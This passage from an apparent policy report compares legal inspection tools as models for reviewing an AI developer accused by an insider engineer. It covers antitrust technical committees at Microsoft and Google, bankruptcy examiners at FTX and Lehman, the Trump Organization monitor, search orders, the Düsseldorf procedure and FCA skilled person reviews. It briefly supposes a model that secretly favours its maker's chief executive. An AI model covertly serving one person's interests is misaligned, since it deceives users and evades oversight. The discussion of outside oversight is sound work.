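The committee's work on technical documentation shows what such access can achieve. Under the judgment, Microsoft had to license the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with Microsoft's servers, so that other companies could build competing servers. Competitors could use a protocol only if Microsoft described it completely and accurately. A lawyer reading the documents would have struggled to tell whether they met that standard, but the committee's engineers could try to build working software from them. They found serious gaps, and in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation and extend the licensing part of the judgment by two years.

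The committee also helped government lawyers deal with specific complaints. After Google complained that Windows Vista's built-in desktop search put competing search programs at a disadvantage, Microsoft agreed in June 2007 to change it.

Critics dispute how much the arrangement helped competition. In 2007 a group of states led by California argued that the judgment had made little difference in the market, where Windows still had a share of more than 90%. The Justice Department thought the judgment had worked, since its purpose was to give competing software a fair chance, not to cut Microsoft's share to a particular level.

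Most of this disagreement is about the terms Microsoft had to meet, and a committee could check compliance with those terms perfectly without bringing competitors back. The delay over the documentation is a better criticism of the inspection itself, or at least of relying on it, because the committee could find defects but couldn't make Microsoft fix them quickly. In January 2008 the judge extended other parts of the judgment because Microsoft still hadn't finished documentation that competitors should have had years earlier, and the oversight didn't end until May 2011.

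The judgment also barred anyone from using the committee's findings or other work as evidence in an enforcement hearing, and its members could not testify. Government lawyers who wanted to prove a breach had to gather the evidence again by other means. This gave Microsoft less reason to treat the committee's engineers as opposing witnesses, but it would have hindered a government that needed proof quickly.

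### The Google technical committee

On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that appear beside search results. After a second trial, on remedies, he ordered Google to share some search data with qualifying competitors and supply them with search results. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) provides for a five-person technical committee to help enforce these terms.

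The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each select one member. A majority of those three selects the other two, so the two members chosen by the government side can outvote Google's. Members must be experts in some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security. Unless the court approves, they can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, and they can't work for either while they serve or for a year afterwards. The parties can object to a candidate only for failing these eligibility rules.

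The committee's powers would suit an AI investigation. On reasonable notice, members can interview any Google employee without interference from the company, copy any document employees hold, and get reasonable access to any system employees can use. They can also study and interact with Google's source code and algorithms. At an AI developer, similar wording would cover usage logs, training data and models, including unreleased versions.

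Mehta also made it hard for Google to put financial pressure on the committee. Google pays for the members, their staff and their consultants, and late payment violates the judgment. If Google thinks a bill is unreasonable, it has ten days to object, and it must prove its case to the court and put the disputed sum into escrow, an account that neither side controls. Any party can ask the court to remove a member who isn't doing the job properly, but the judge decides. In Glencore's case, by contrast, prosecutors ended the monitor's work with a two-sentence submission to a court.

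Members report in writing to the government side every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. If they have reason to believe that Google may have broken or evaded the judgment, they must tell the government side immediately. They can't make public statements about their work.

The committee can take up complaints from outsiders before anyone has proved them, but only within the limits of the judgment. It has no general power to look for wrongdoing at Google. If an engineer told the committee that Google was secretly giving competitors inferior data, members could read the relevant code and question the people who wrote it. They wouldn't need a new finding, because Mehta's original ruling already supports the inspection.

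### Setting up the Google committee in 2026

Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026), the Justice Department had chosen Tammy Savage, who became chair; the Colorado group had chosen Gerry Campbell; and Google had chosen John Abowd, a professor.

The two sides soon argued over pay and hours. The government side wanted full-time members with three-year terms and salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives. Google wanted part-time members with pay closer to what expert witnesses in the case had received. It also preferred one-year terms, so that pay could fall if the workload did. Google had an obvious interest in a cheaper and less busy committee, but it was reasonable to question whether the work would stay full-time after the initial rush.

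The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes how slowly the work began.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Mehta issues the final judgment |
| 21 January 2026 | Mehta appoints the first three members |
| 30 March | All three have signed agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity |
| 2 April | The government side passes on the committee's request for advice on data security |
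| 14 April | Google sends its first draft of a source code agreement |
| 27 April | The committee makes its first demand for documents |
| 1 May | Google hands over documents, and the three members name their choices for the other two seats |
| 4 May | The source code agreement is still unsigned |

The first demand for documents came 143 days after the judgment, and Google answered it within four days. But according to the government side, more than a month after the security request, Google had still not supplied the information or arranged an interview with the right employee.

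Some of the delay reflects the scale of the task. The judgment runs for six years, and Mehta expected the committee to need one year to set itself up. Its members had to create a legal entity, hire a finance controller and a head of human resources, and build secure computer systems. A reviewer sent to check one accusation could skip much of this but would still need terms on pay, confidentiality, legal liability and source code. The Google parties spent more than two months negotiating the first three. An attorney general who wanted a quick inspection would do well to have those contracts drafted, and perhaps a reviewer chosen, before any accusation arrived.

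In May the parties disagreed about how much Google could see of the confidential information that competitors and other outsiders gave the committee. Google wanted everything the committee had considered when making a recommendation. The government side offered only what the committee had relied on for the important parts of its reasoning, leaving out duplicates. Mehta largely sided with the government in his *Order* of 29 May (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). He worried that outsiders would hold back if Google automatically saw what they submitted.

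Google had also argued that due process entitled it to the fuller disclosure. Mehta replied that Google had cited no authority for giving a defendant that much disclosure after judgment. A company under interim review could make a stronger due process argument, because no court would yet have ruled against it. It might demand everything the reviewer had considered, including the engineer's statement and perhaps the engineer's name.

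Google did better at a hearing on 23 June. May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Judge Mehta thought Google deserved more information about the committee, and that he expected the parties to resolve future disputes "very quickly".

By August the committee's members were asking for more protection for their staff. Mehta's judgment already spares members from testifying about their work. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 14 August, both sides proposed extending this protection to staff, except in cases of wilful misconduct. They were still discussing how far Google should cover the losses of members and staff if they are sued over their work.

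The same report proposed clearer limits on the jobs that members and staff could take in the year after they leave. The proposed list of competitors includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI. An AI specialist who joined the committee therefore could not work for most of Google's main AI competitors for a year after leaving, unless the court made an exception. These limits guard against members favouring a future employer, but they will probably deter some of the best-qualified people. An attorney general choosing someone to inspect OpenAI or Anthropic would face the same trade-off, because most other employers of the likely candidates would be competitors.

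The parties have also continued to argue over what the remedies should be. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google told the trial court the government side was seeking measures beyond what the judge had intended.

### The effect of the appeals

Both sides appealed Mehta's rulings, but neither asked him to halt the preparatory work, as Arnao and colleagues note. The committee has therefore been hiring staff and requesting documents while a higher court considers whether Google broke the law.

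In July, the government side asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly ruling and reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, October 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for priority, with oral argument as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

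The committee's powers all come from the judgment, so it will lose its legal basis if Google wins outright on appeal. By then its members may have seen a good deal of confidential material. The court could order them to return documents and not to disclose what they had learned, but they would still know it. Interim review carries a similar risk for an AI developer, with less justification, because Google had a full trial before any outsider could demand its source code.

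### Using these models before a finding

The two committees are good evidence that outside engineers can inspect a large technology company in detail, and that a court can require the company to cooperate and pay. But Microsoft's committee followed a ruling that the company had broken the law and then a settlement, and Google's followed two trials. A judge could not cite either case as authority to order a similar inspection based on the engineer's statement alone.

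The committees also had a different task, which was to compare a company's behaviour with written obligations, such as a duty to document a protocol or supply certain data. A reviewer in the engineer's case would have to reconstruct past events, including some that the chief executive may have tried to keep out of the logs. Access to code and staff would help with both tasks, but success at the first is only partial evidence that a reviewer could do the second.

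To use Rule 53, an attorney general would first have to sue the developer in federal court, or in state court under any equivalent rule. The judge could then appoint a master to carry out a narrow technical task before trial and report only to the court and the parties. This would avoid the problem that ended Lessig's appointment, because the judge would still decide what the facts meant in law.

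But a lawsuit is normally public from the day it is filed. The attorney general would have to accuse the company publicly before getting the inspection meant to show whether a lawsuit was justified. A judge might seal parts of the complaint, but news that a state had sued over secret political use of a model could do much of the damage on its own.

The developer would also know about the master in advance, because Rule 53 gives it the right to comment on the appointment. A chief executive with something to hide could use that time to delete logs or the suspect version of the model. The judge would first need to order the company to preserve both, and someone would have to check that it complied.

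The company could remove many of these obstacles by agreeing to the inspection, since Rule 53 allows a master to perform any duties the parties consent to. If the company refused, the attorney general would need a court willing to impose a reviewer before trial, as a New York state judge did when he appointed an interim monitor for the Trump Organization in 2022.

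## Bankruptcy examiners

A bankruptcy examiner investigates a bankrupt company (the debtor) and reports to the court. Compliance monitors and technical committees start work after an admission or a ruling, and a special master needs a lawsuit, but an examiner needs none of these. If the debtor owes enough money, the court must appoint an examiner on request, even if nobody has produced evidence of wrongdoing.

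### Sections 1104 and 1106

A company that files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 usually keeps running its business while it works out a plan to pay its creditors. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lets courts bring in an outsider, either a trustee, who takes over the company and can run its business, or an examiner, who investigates but normally leaves the managers in charge.

A court must appoint a trustee if someone shows cause, such as fraud or gross mismanagement, or if a trustee would serve the interests of creditors and shareholders. If it doesn't appoint one, a creditor, a shareholder or another "party in interest" can ask for an examiner at any time before the court approves the plan. So can the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases and, despite the name, doesn't take over companies. After a hearing, the court must order an examination on either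 of two grounds:

- An examiner would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate, meaning the company's assets.
- The company has more than $5 million in fixed, unsecured debts, leaving out what it owes to insiders or for goods, services and taxes.

The first ground leaves the judge to decide whether an investigation is worthwhile, while the second depends on a sum that anyone can check against the company's accounts. Congress wrote the second ground in 1978 as a compromise. The Senate's bill would have required a trustee for every large public company that went bankrupt, whereas the House wanted courts to weigh the need for an outsider against the cost. According to the legislative history in the U.S. Code (2024), the compromise requires an examiner in large cases to ensure that possible fraud by the company's present managers is adequately investigated. The threshold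 is still $5 million, so most large companies in bankruptcy probably exceed it.

The US Trustee chooses the examiner after consulting the parties, and the judge approves the choice. Judges therefore don't have to choose someone who will later appear before them in a dispute. The examiner can't be a creditor, shareholder or insider of the company, can't have worked for it in the two years before the bankruptcy, and can't have an interest that conflicts with the estate's.

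Under section 1106 of the Bankruptcy Code, the examiner investigates the debtor company's conduct, finances and business, unless the court narrows the task. The examiner must file a report as soon as practicable, including any facts about fraud, dishonesty or mismanagement. To compel documents and testimony, examiners generally rely on Bankruptcy Rule 2004, which lets a court order almost anyone to answer questions about the debtor's affairs. Creditors can use the rule too. In 2012, a creditors' committee invoked it to investigate dealings between the mortgage company Residential Capital and its parent, Ally, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York.

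### The FTX ruling

Some judges used to refuse to appoint examiners even when the debts were large enough to qualify. As the law firm Mintz (2024) explains, the estate pays for the examination, and these judges thought it wasteful to duplicate an investigation that creditors or new managers had already begun. The statute directs the court to appoint an examiner to conduct such an investigation "as is appropriate", and they read that phrase as allowing them to refuse. The 2012 *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Berkshire Hathaway’s Motion to Appoint an Examiner*, also from the Residential Capital case, noted that courts disagreed about whether they could refuse.

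The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led to a clearer answer. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had just handed control to John Ray, a specialist in failed companies. The US Trustee asked for an examiner on 1 December. FTX's new managers and its creditors' committee objected, although they conceded that three of the main FTX companies met the debt threshold, according to a court filing by the U.S. Trustee (2023). FTX's lawyers warned that an examination could cost $100 million, as *Third Circuit Orders the Appointment of an Independent Examiner* (2024) reports. They also said an examination would repeat work already under way and endanger the codes protecting the company's cryptocurrency. The bankruptcy judge refused the request.

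The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, reversed the judge's refusal to appoint an examiner in January 2024. In *In re FTX Trading Ltd*, Judge Restrepo (2024) wrote for the court that "shall" is a command and that "as is appropriate" describes the investigation, not the decision to appoint an examiner. If judges could refuse in large cases, the second ground for appointment would add nothing to the first. The Sixth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 1990.

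Restrepo held that cost and duplication were irrelevant once the conditions were met, but he answered the objections anyway. An examiner would be disinterested and would report publicly, while FTX's managers and creditors had a financial stake in the case and no duty to publish their findings. There was more reason to want an outsider because FTX's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had advised the company before its collapse. He also saw little evidence that mandatory appointments would lead to a large number of requests. A government lawyer had told the court that the US Trustee asked for fewer than ten examiners in fiscal year 2022, more than three decades after the Sixth Circuit's ruling.

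Judges still control an examination's scope, length and cost, and the FTX judge used that control to keep the examination small. In March 2024, nearly 16 months after the US Trustee requested an examiner, he approved the appointment of Robert Cleary. A jury had already convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The judge told Cleary to summarise and assess other people's investigations and recommend any further ones. Cleary generally did not interview witnesses or read original documents that FTX's lawyers or the government had already reviewed.

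Cleary delivered his findings two months later in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024). He found no error in the decision to let Sullivan & Cromwell represent FTX, but recommended three further inquiries, including one into the firm's work on Bankman-Fried's purchase of shares in the trading company Robinhood. A second report that September concluded that the firm had not ignored "red flags" in that work, according to *Examiner finds Sullivan & Cromwell didn't ignore 'red flags'* (The Block, 2024).

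The first report also summarised how FTX had treated whistleblowers. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven of them, and concluded that FTX's lawyers had paid them off without properly investigating their claims. One executive wrote to Bankman-Fried and others that FTX was misleading regulators and investors. A company lawyer suggested an apology from the executive, who later left with a settlement worth more than $16 million. An in-house lawyer at FTX's sister company, Alameda, questioned how it handled customer funds, lost the job within three months and received $2 million.

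Cleary took these accounts from Quinn Emanuel's work and from a pending lawsuit, without investigating them again. If they are right, several insiders had described serious problems before the collapse, and FTX had paid for their silence or at least their departure. The mandatory appointment put these accounts in a public report, but too late to help the customers. It also didn't guarantee a thorough new investigation, since a judge who must appoint an examiner can still give the examiner very little to do.

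### Matthew Lee's warning at Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Its examiner, the Chicago lawyer Anton Valukas, had a far broader task than Cleary. He had access to Lehman's systems and documents and interviewed its directors, executives and auditors. His work took about 14 months, from January 2009 to March 2010, and cost the estate tens of millions of dollars. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) runs to nine volumes and more than 2,100 pages.

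One part of the report traces what happened after an insider made an accusation. On 16 May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president responsible for Lehman's global balance sheet, wrote to senior managers with six concerns, including that nobody had properly substantiated tens of billions of dollars in balances. The board's audit committee wanted every allegation investigated, and Lehman brought in its outside auditor, Ernst & Young, to help.

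When two Ernst & Young auditors, William Schlich and Hillary Hansen, interviewed Lee on 12 June, he raised a matter that was not in his letter, an accounting method called Repo 105. In an ordinary repo, a bank raises cash by selling assets and promising to buy them back within days. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the assets stay on the bank's balance sheet. In a Repo 105 deal, as extracts from the report in Institutional Investor explain, Lehman did the same with assets worth at least 105% of the cash, and accounting rules then let it record a sale and take the assets off its balance sheet. Lee told the auditors that Lehman had moved $50 billion of assets this way at the end of the last quarter and brought them back about a week later. This made the bank look less indebted than it was on the day it reported its finances.

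Hansen wrote the figure down. She and Schlich then asked Gerard Reilly, a Lehman finance executive, about it. He said he knew nothing about it, and they did not pursue it further. Ernst & Young spoke to the audit committee the day after Lee's interview and met it again on 8 July, but did not mention the allegation either time. On 10 July the firm signed off on its review of Lehman's quarterly accounts.

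Lehman's internal review did no better. Beth Rudofker, the head of internal audit, presented it to the committee on 22 July, with Ernst & Young present. In *Audit Committee Meeting*, Rudofker (2008) reported that the review had found "no material issues". Her role was awkward because Lee had complained that senior internal auditors lacked the necessary expertise and, when questioned about this, had criticised her own work. In her presentation, she attributed his letter to frustration over resources and noted that Lehman had already decided to cut his job when he sent it. The presentation did not mention Repo 105, and she later told Valukas that Ernst & Young had never passed the allegation on to her.

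Valukas reconstructed this from Hansen's handwritten notes, committee minutes, emails and interviews. Schlich didn't remember Lee mentioning Repo 105, but he accepted the notes were genuine. Lehman's records showed Lee was right about the amount. The bank had used Repo 105 to remove $50.38 billion from its balance sheet at the end of May 2008, and $49.1 billion at the end of February. An Ernst & Young document from the previous year's audit had treated an item of about $1.8 billion as large enough to matter.

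Valukas was more cautious about the legal consequences. He found "colorable claims" against several executives and Ernst & Young, meaning there was enough evidence for a court to find against them. He didn't decide whether Repo 105 broke the accounting rules, because accounts can mislead investors even if they follow the rules. Accountancy Age's *E&Y “negligent” in Lehman audits, report claims* made his findings sound more like a verdict than they were. Ernst & Young replied that its last full audit covered the year to November 2007 and that those accounts were fair. Several Lehman directors told Valukas that they would have wanted to know about Repo 105, but one, Henry Kaufman, didn't think $50 billion was significant.

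The examination didn't confirm everything Lee alleged. Rudofker's team found support for most of the $34.6 billion in allegedly unsubstantiated balances. But the examination is good evidence that an outsider with full access can settle a specific factual claim that the company's own review missed. It also shows why access matters more than the insider's motives. Lehman had grounds to see Lee as a frustrated employee on his way out, yet his figure was right. The auditors could have checked it in Lehman's records, but they asked an executive and accepted his answer, much as the SEC's staff had relied on Madoff.

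### An examiner for a working AI developer

The trigger is the most useful part of this model for the engineer's accusation. A legislature could let an attorney general request an inspection of any AI developer above a certain size, measured perhaps by revenue or by the computing power used for training. The attorney general would only have to show that the developer was big enough. The engineer's evidence could be thin, and the request wouldn't have to mention it, which would help protect the engineer's identity.

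A power to inspect developers without grounds for suspicion would avoid disputes over evidence, but it would be easier to abuse. An attorney general could use it to harass a developer for political reasons. Investors might also treat each request as a sign of trouble, unless officials inspected some companies routinely. A judge could limit both the reasons for an inspection and its scope, although the FTX case shows that a judge can narrow an investigation drastically.

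Bankruptcy also provides a justification for review that would not apply to a solvent AI developer. A company in Chapter 11 has usually asked the court to protect it from its creditors, whose money its managers may have lost. A developer's size might justify regular supervision, particularly if its models could do serious harm, but a legislature would have to make that case separately.

The chief executive would be a bigger obstacle in a review of an AI developer than in most bankruptcy examinations. Lehman had collapsed before Valukas arrived, and Bankman-Fried had left FTX more than a year before Cleary arrived. Neither examiner had to get past a powerful chief executive who was still running a successful company. Under bankruptcy law, the US Trustee must ask the court for a trustee to take over if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the current chief executive took part in fraud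 or crime in managing the company. Replacing the head of an AI developer on one engineer's word would be far too drastic, but the rule illustrates the risk of leaving a suspect in control of the staff and records that a reviewer needs.

An examiner's report is public by default, although a court can seal some material. A working developer could therefore suffer as Level Global did, even if the report cleared the developer. Restrepo counted the public report as one of an examiner's main advantages, and he was probably right for a company that has already failed.

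Valukas's findings came almost 22 months after Lee's letter and 18 months after Lehman's collapse. Nobody can know whether an earlier inspection would have saved the bank, which had many other problems. But in June 2008 Lee gave the auditors a figure they could check against Lehman's own records. A reviewer with access to those records might have confirmed it within weeks, in time to tell the audit committee before Lehman published its next accounts.

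## Inspections ordered before any finding of wrongdoing

Courts and regulators sometimes send an outsider into a working business before anyone has decided whether it did anything wrong. Four such procedures test the first premise of the argument for interim review, that a confidential inspection can rest on weaker evidence than a public finding. They are the interim monitor in New York, the search order in England, the "Düsseldorf procedure" in German patent cases, and the skilled person review in UK financial regulation. The evidence required ranges from an extremely strong case to none, depending largely on how much the inspection could damage an innocent company.

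### An interim monitor at the Trump Organization

In September 2022, after a three-year investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Donald Trump, his company and several of its executives. She accused them of inflating the value of his assets in financial statements for banks and insurers, and asked the court to appoint an independent monitor until the case ended. Justice Arthur Engoron, the trial judge, agreed on 3 November, before the defendants had answered her complaint.

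Engoron decided *People v Trump* (2022) in the New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court. He required James to show that she was likely to win and that the balance of fairness between the two sides favoured an order. Applicants for a preliminary injunction usually have to show irreparable harm as well, but Engoron ruled that James did not, because she was suing under Executive Law section 63(12), a broad state law against fraud in business. She also didn't have to prove that anyone had meant to deceive.

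She had plenty of evidence. For several years, Trump's financial statements listed his Manhattan apartment as 30,000 square feet, though nobody disputed that it was 10,996. The defendants offered no statement from anyone with personal knowledge to rebut her documents. Engoron also held Trump's refusal to answer more than 400 questions under oath against him.

The order barred the defendants from selling or transferring major assets without giving the court and James 14 days' notice, and the monitor was to check that they complied. Each side could propose up to three candidates and comment on the other's. James wanted someone who could call on forensic accountants and proposed Barbara Jones (New York Attorney General, 2022), the retired judge who had screened the material seized from Michael Cohen. Engoron chose her on 14 November and later told her to report any unusual, suspicious or fraudulent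 activity, according to Law & Crime.

The Trump Organization had to pay Jones, describe its whole structure and holdings within two weeks of her appointment, and give her 30 days' notice of any restructuring. It also had to give her its financial disclosures to lenders and insurers, along with any non-privileged document she reasonably needed to check them. If she concluded that the defendants had violated the order, she had to tell James, the defendants and the court immediately.

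The defendants complained that this amounted to nationalising the company. Engoron replied that they were confusing a monitor, who oversees a business, with a receiver, who controls it. The defendants could still ask him for permission to sell assets, and they could appeal. Later that month, an appeals court refused to suspend the order, according to JURIST's *NY appellate judge denies Trump request to stop installation of watchdog* (2022).

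Engoron found the defendants liable for fraud in September 2023 and later imposed a penalty of nearly $500 million. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out the penalty as excessive but upheld the judgment, according to Pompilio's *N.Y. Appeals Court Voids Fine, Upholds Judgement Against Trump* (2025). One of the five judges thought James had no power to bring the case, and two thought the trial court's errors required a new, narrower trial. Four of the five still agreed on an order so that the parties could appeal a final decision to the state's highest court (New York State Bar Association, 2025).

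The judgment's requirement for a monitor survived but was on hold pending a further appeal, Bloomberg Tax reported in *Trump's $464 Million NY Civil Fraud Penalty Tossed on Appeal*. That appeal was still undecided in November 2026 (Simpson 2026, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*). Trump's lawyers argue that New York has used section 63(12) only against persistent fraud that causes widespread harm to consumers, and that none of his lenders or insurers ever complained. If the court accepts this, New York's attorney general will have a much weaker basis for requesting monitors like Jones.

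The case is useful because Engoron appointed a monitor for a solvent company before any trial and left its owners in charge. But James had far more than one insider's word. The statute had let her demand documents and testimony before she sued. By the time Engoron appointed the monitor, he was already writing publicly of the defendants' "demonstrated propensity to engage in persistent fraud", which fell just short of a finding of wrongdoing.

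Jones watched new transactions, while James's lawyers dealt with the old ones. A similar monitor at an AI developer could stop the chief executive from deleting logs or misusing the model again, but somebody else would have to establish what had already happened, which is what the engineer's accusation calls for.

### The English search order

A search order requires the defendant in a civil case to let named people enter its premises, search for documents or other items, and take them as evidence. The Encyclopedia of Private International Law's *Freezing injunctions and search orders* notes that lawyers used to call it an Anton Piller order, after a case that began with two insiders.

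Anton Piller, a German company, made electric motors and generators, which its agent, Manufacturing Processes, sold in England. In October 1975 the agent's commercial manager and sales manager told Piller that their employer was secretly passing Piller's drawings to German competitors. Piller wanted to sue, but feared that the agent would destroy the evidence if it heard about the case. Piller's lawyers asked a judge to order an inspection without telling the agent.

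The judge, Mr Justice Brightman, agreed that there was strong initial evidence of copying and ordered the agent to stop, but he refused the inspection. He thought such orders could become "an instrument of oppression" when a rich company accused a "small man" and the court had heard only one side.

The appeal judges overruled him after a hearing in private. In the Court of Appeal's *Anton Piller KG v Manufacturing Processes Ltd & Ors* (1975), Lord Denning accepted that a court might well distrust "defectors", but these two had brought documents. One was a telex from a competitor promising that its prototype would have exactly the same features as Piller's machine. Lord Justice Ormrod set three conditions for future orders:

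- The applicant has an extremely strong case on the evidence so far.
- The actual or potential damage to the applicant is very serious.
- There is clear evidence that the defendant has incriminating material and a real possibility that it will destroy the material if warned.

Denning added that the inspection should do no real harm to the defendant or its case. He also insisted that the order was not a search warrant. English courts had held since *Entick v Carrington* in 1765 that officials could not force their way into someone's home to look for incriminating papers, and he did not want to weaken that rule. The order required the defendant to let the visitors in. The defendant could refuse, but risked punishment for contempt of court, and the trial judge could treat the refusal as evidence of guilt.

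The inspection only partly succeeded. Piller's lawyers found relevant documents, but one of the agent's directors was abroad with one of the most important files, and the lawyers doubted that it had come back intact. A chief executive who could delete a model or logs remotely might do more damage within minutes of receiving the order.

Parliament put search orders on a statutory footing in 1997. The court rules now require an independent supervising solicitor, a role that judges developed in the early 1990s after heavy-handed searches. The solicitor must know how search orders work and come from a different firm from the applicant's lawyers. The solicitor delivers the order, explains it in plain language, and tells the defendant about its right to take legal advice and to ask the court to change or cancel the order. The solicitor then supervises the search and reports on it. Searches normally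 take place during weekday office hours. The applicant must also promise to compensate the defendant if the court later orders it. Piller, as a foreign company, had to back this promise with a £10,000 bond.

Later judges have been wary of these orders. The court in *Lock International Plc v Beswick* said that even overwhelming evidence of misconduct might not justify one, because a secret hearing goes against the normal principles of justice even when the defendant is guilty. Critics say the strict conditions have not prevented abuse in Britain or Canada. They have called the order a "private search warrant" and the "stealth bomber of litigation", according to an article from York University in Toronto.

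The engineer would probably fail Ormrod's test. Piller's insiders were believable because of the documents they brought, but the engineer has so far only made a statement. Piller was also protecting its own business, while the engineer has no drawings or customers to lose.

### The Düsseldorf procedure

German patent courts face a similar problem when a company suspects that a machine inside a competitor's factory uses its invention. The patent holder can't buy the machine or examine it from outside, and may lose an expensive lawsuit if its suspicion is wrong. According to the Kluwer Patent Blog, judges in Düsseldorf developed a way to check such suspicions well before the German Patent Act provided for one.

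Under section 140c of the Act, the patent holder must show a "sufficient probability" that the company is infringing the patent. Suspicion alone isn't enough, but complete proof isn't necessary, since the purpose of the inspection is to get it. *Securing Evidence in Patent Cases by Means of Inspection* (Woll and Müller-Stoy, 2025) says that patent holders often succeed by showing that the machine has most of the patented features, for instance from its manual or advertising, and giving concrete reasons to suspect the rest. The patent holder must also have no other reasonable way to get the evidence.

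WIPO's *Gathering of information*, part of a guide for judges from the UN agency for intellectual property, describes the usual steps:

1. The court appoints an independent expert and orders the company to tolerate an inspection, usually without hearing from it first.
2. The expert arrives with the patent holder's lawyers, and typically gives the company about two hours to call its own. The patent holder and its staff must stay away.
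3. The expert examines the machine or process, takes photographs and screenshots, and may download code if the order allows it. If the company refuses entry, a bailiff can enforce the order with help from the police.
4. The expert writes a report on whether the company seems to be infringing the patent, which goes to the court and the lawyers on both sides. The patent holder's lawyers may not discuss it with their own client.
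5. The company argues for keeping its secrets, and the court decides whether the patent holder can see the report.

If the expert finds no infringement, the court keeps the report from the patent holder. If the expert finds infringement, the court may release the whole report or black out trade secrets that the patent holder doesn't need. Germany's Federal Court of Justice approved the secrecy arrangement in *Lichtbogenschnürung* ("arc constriction"). According to WIPO, the Federal Court held that the lawyers' duty of silence protects the accused company well enough, so the company generally can't insist that they receive only a redacted copy.

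The patent holder also takes a financial risk. If the inspection finds no infringement, the patent holder must pay for the proceedings and compensate the inspected company for losses such as interrupted production. For typical disputes worth between €500,000 and €5 million, Woll and Müller-Stoy put the cost risk at €50,000 to €250,000. This may help explain why even the busiest German courts handle only a handful of these applications a year.

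Many EU countries share a Unified Patent Court, whose Düsseldorf division uses a similar procedure under its own rules. On 21 November 2025, Topsoe asked the division to order an inspection in a dispute with SYPOX and another German company, neither of which it had sued. The Unified Patent Court (2025) issued its order four days later.

The proceedings that followed took much longer. In May 2026 the Unified Patent Court (2026) was reviewing the order and dealing with a challenge to the experts. In late August, nine months after the application, it was still dealing with disclosure of the inspection results and protection of the confidential information in them. Under rules like these, an attorney general could have an AI developer inspected quickly but still wait most of a year to use the reviewer's findings, unless the reviewer could report directly to the attorney general.

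This procedure is the best precedent for the engineer's case. A neutral technical expert checks an unproven accusation at a working company, with little or no warning, and if the accusation is false, the accuser need never see a report. The comparison is weakest on what the expert has to determine. A patent lists the features a machine must have to infringe it, and the machine is usually still there to examine. Nobody has written an equivalent list for a model that secretly favours its maker's chief executive, and the logs of past use may be incomplete.

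### Skilled person reviews of UK financial firms

Under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, can require an outside expert's report on a firm without accusing it of anything. According to the official notes to the original section, the regulator must reasonably need the report to do its work.

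The FCA's *Reports by skilled persons* gives examples of when the regulator might ask for such a report. Some involve suspicion, such as signs of money laundering or concern about whoever controls the firm. Others are routine, such as a merger, a new computer system or a move into a different line of business. The regulator doesn't have to reach any particular level of suspicion, though it does weigh how likely and how serious a breach seems, the cost, and whether it can trust the firm to look into the matter itself.

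The FCA normally talks to the firm first about the scope of the review, the cost and who should carry it out. It then sends written notice of the purpose, scope and timetable. The "skilled person" can be an accountant, a lawyer or a technologist, and must be detached enough to give an objective opinion. Either the firm hires someone the FCA has approved, or the FCA appoints someone itself, which it may prefer if a matter is urgent or sensitive.

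The firm must give the reviewer all reasonable assistance, including access to its records during business hours. If the firm hires the reviewer, it must also release them from any duty of confidentiality that would stop them from informing the FCA, and it can usually comment on the report before the FCA receives it. If the FCA appoints the reviewer, they report to it directly. The law restricts what reviewers can disclose to anyone else, and the FCA can tell them not to discuss particular matters with the firm. In the engineer's case, a rule like this could keep the engineer's name from the chief executive.

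The FCA orders reviews routinely, though not often. It commissioned eight between April and June 2026, according to its *Skilled person reviews*, and in every case the firm hired the reviewer.

The best-known review concerned Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). In November 2013 a public report by Lawrence Tomlinson alleged that RBS was mistreating small businesses in its Global Restructuring Group, the unit for customers in financial trouble, and had pushed healthy businesses into the unit to profit from them. In January 2014 the FCA appointed Promontory, a consultancy, to find out whether this was true. It made the appointment directly and had RBS pay, according to the FCA's notice to the bank.

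Promontory examined 207 customers' cases, 178 chosen as a representative sample and 29 from people who had contacted Tomlinson. This mix let it check his sources' accounts without relying only on unhappy customers. RBS supplied almost 1.5 million pages of documents and 270,000 emails. Promontory delivered its report in September 2016, 32 months after its appointment.

The FCA's *Final Summary* (2017) reports that Promontory rejected the most serious allegations. Promontory found that the customers it studied were already in clear financial difficulty when RBS moved them to the unit, and that the bank had not set out to engineer their transfer. But it also found widespread mistreatment, including misleading communication, poorly supported valuations and too much emphasis on raising prices. RBS disputed many of these conclusions but admitted that it had sometimes fallen short of its own standards.

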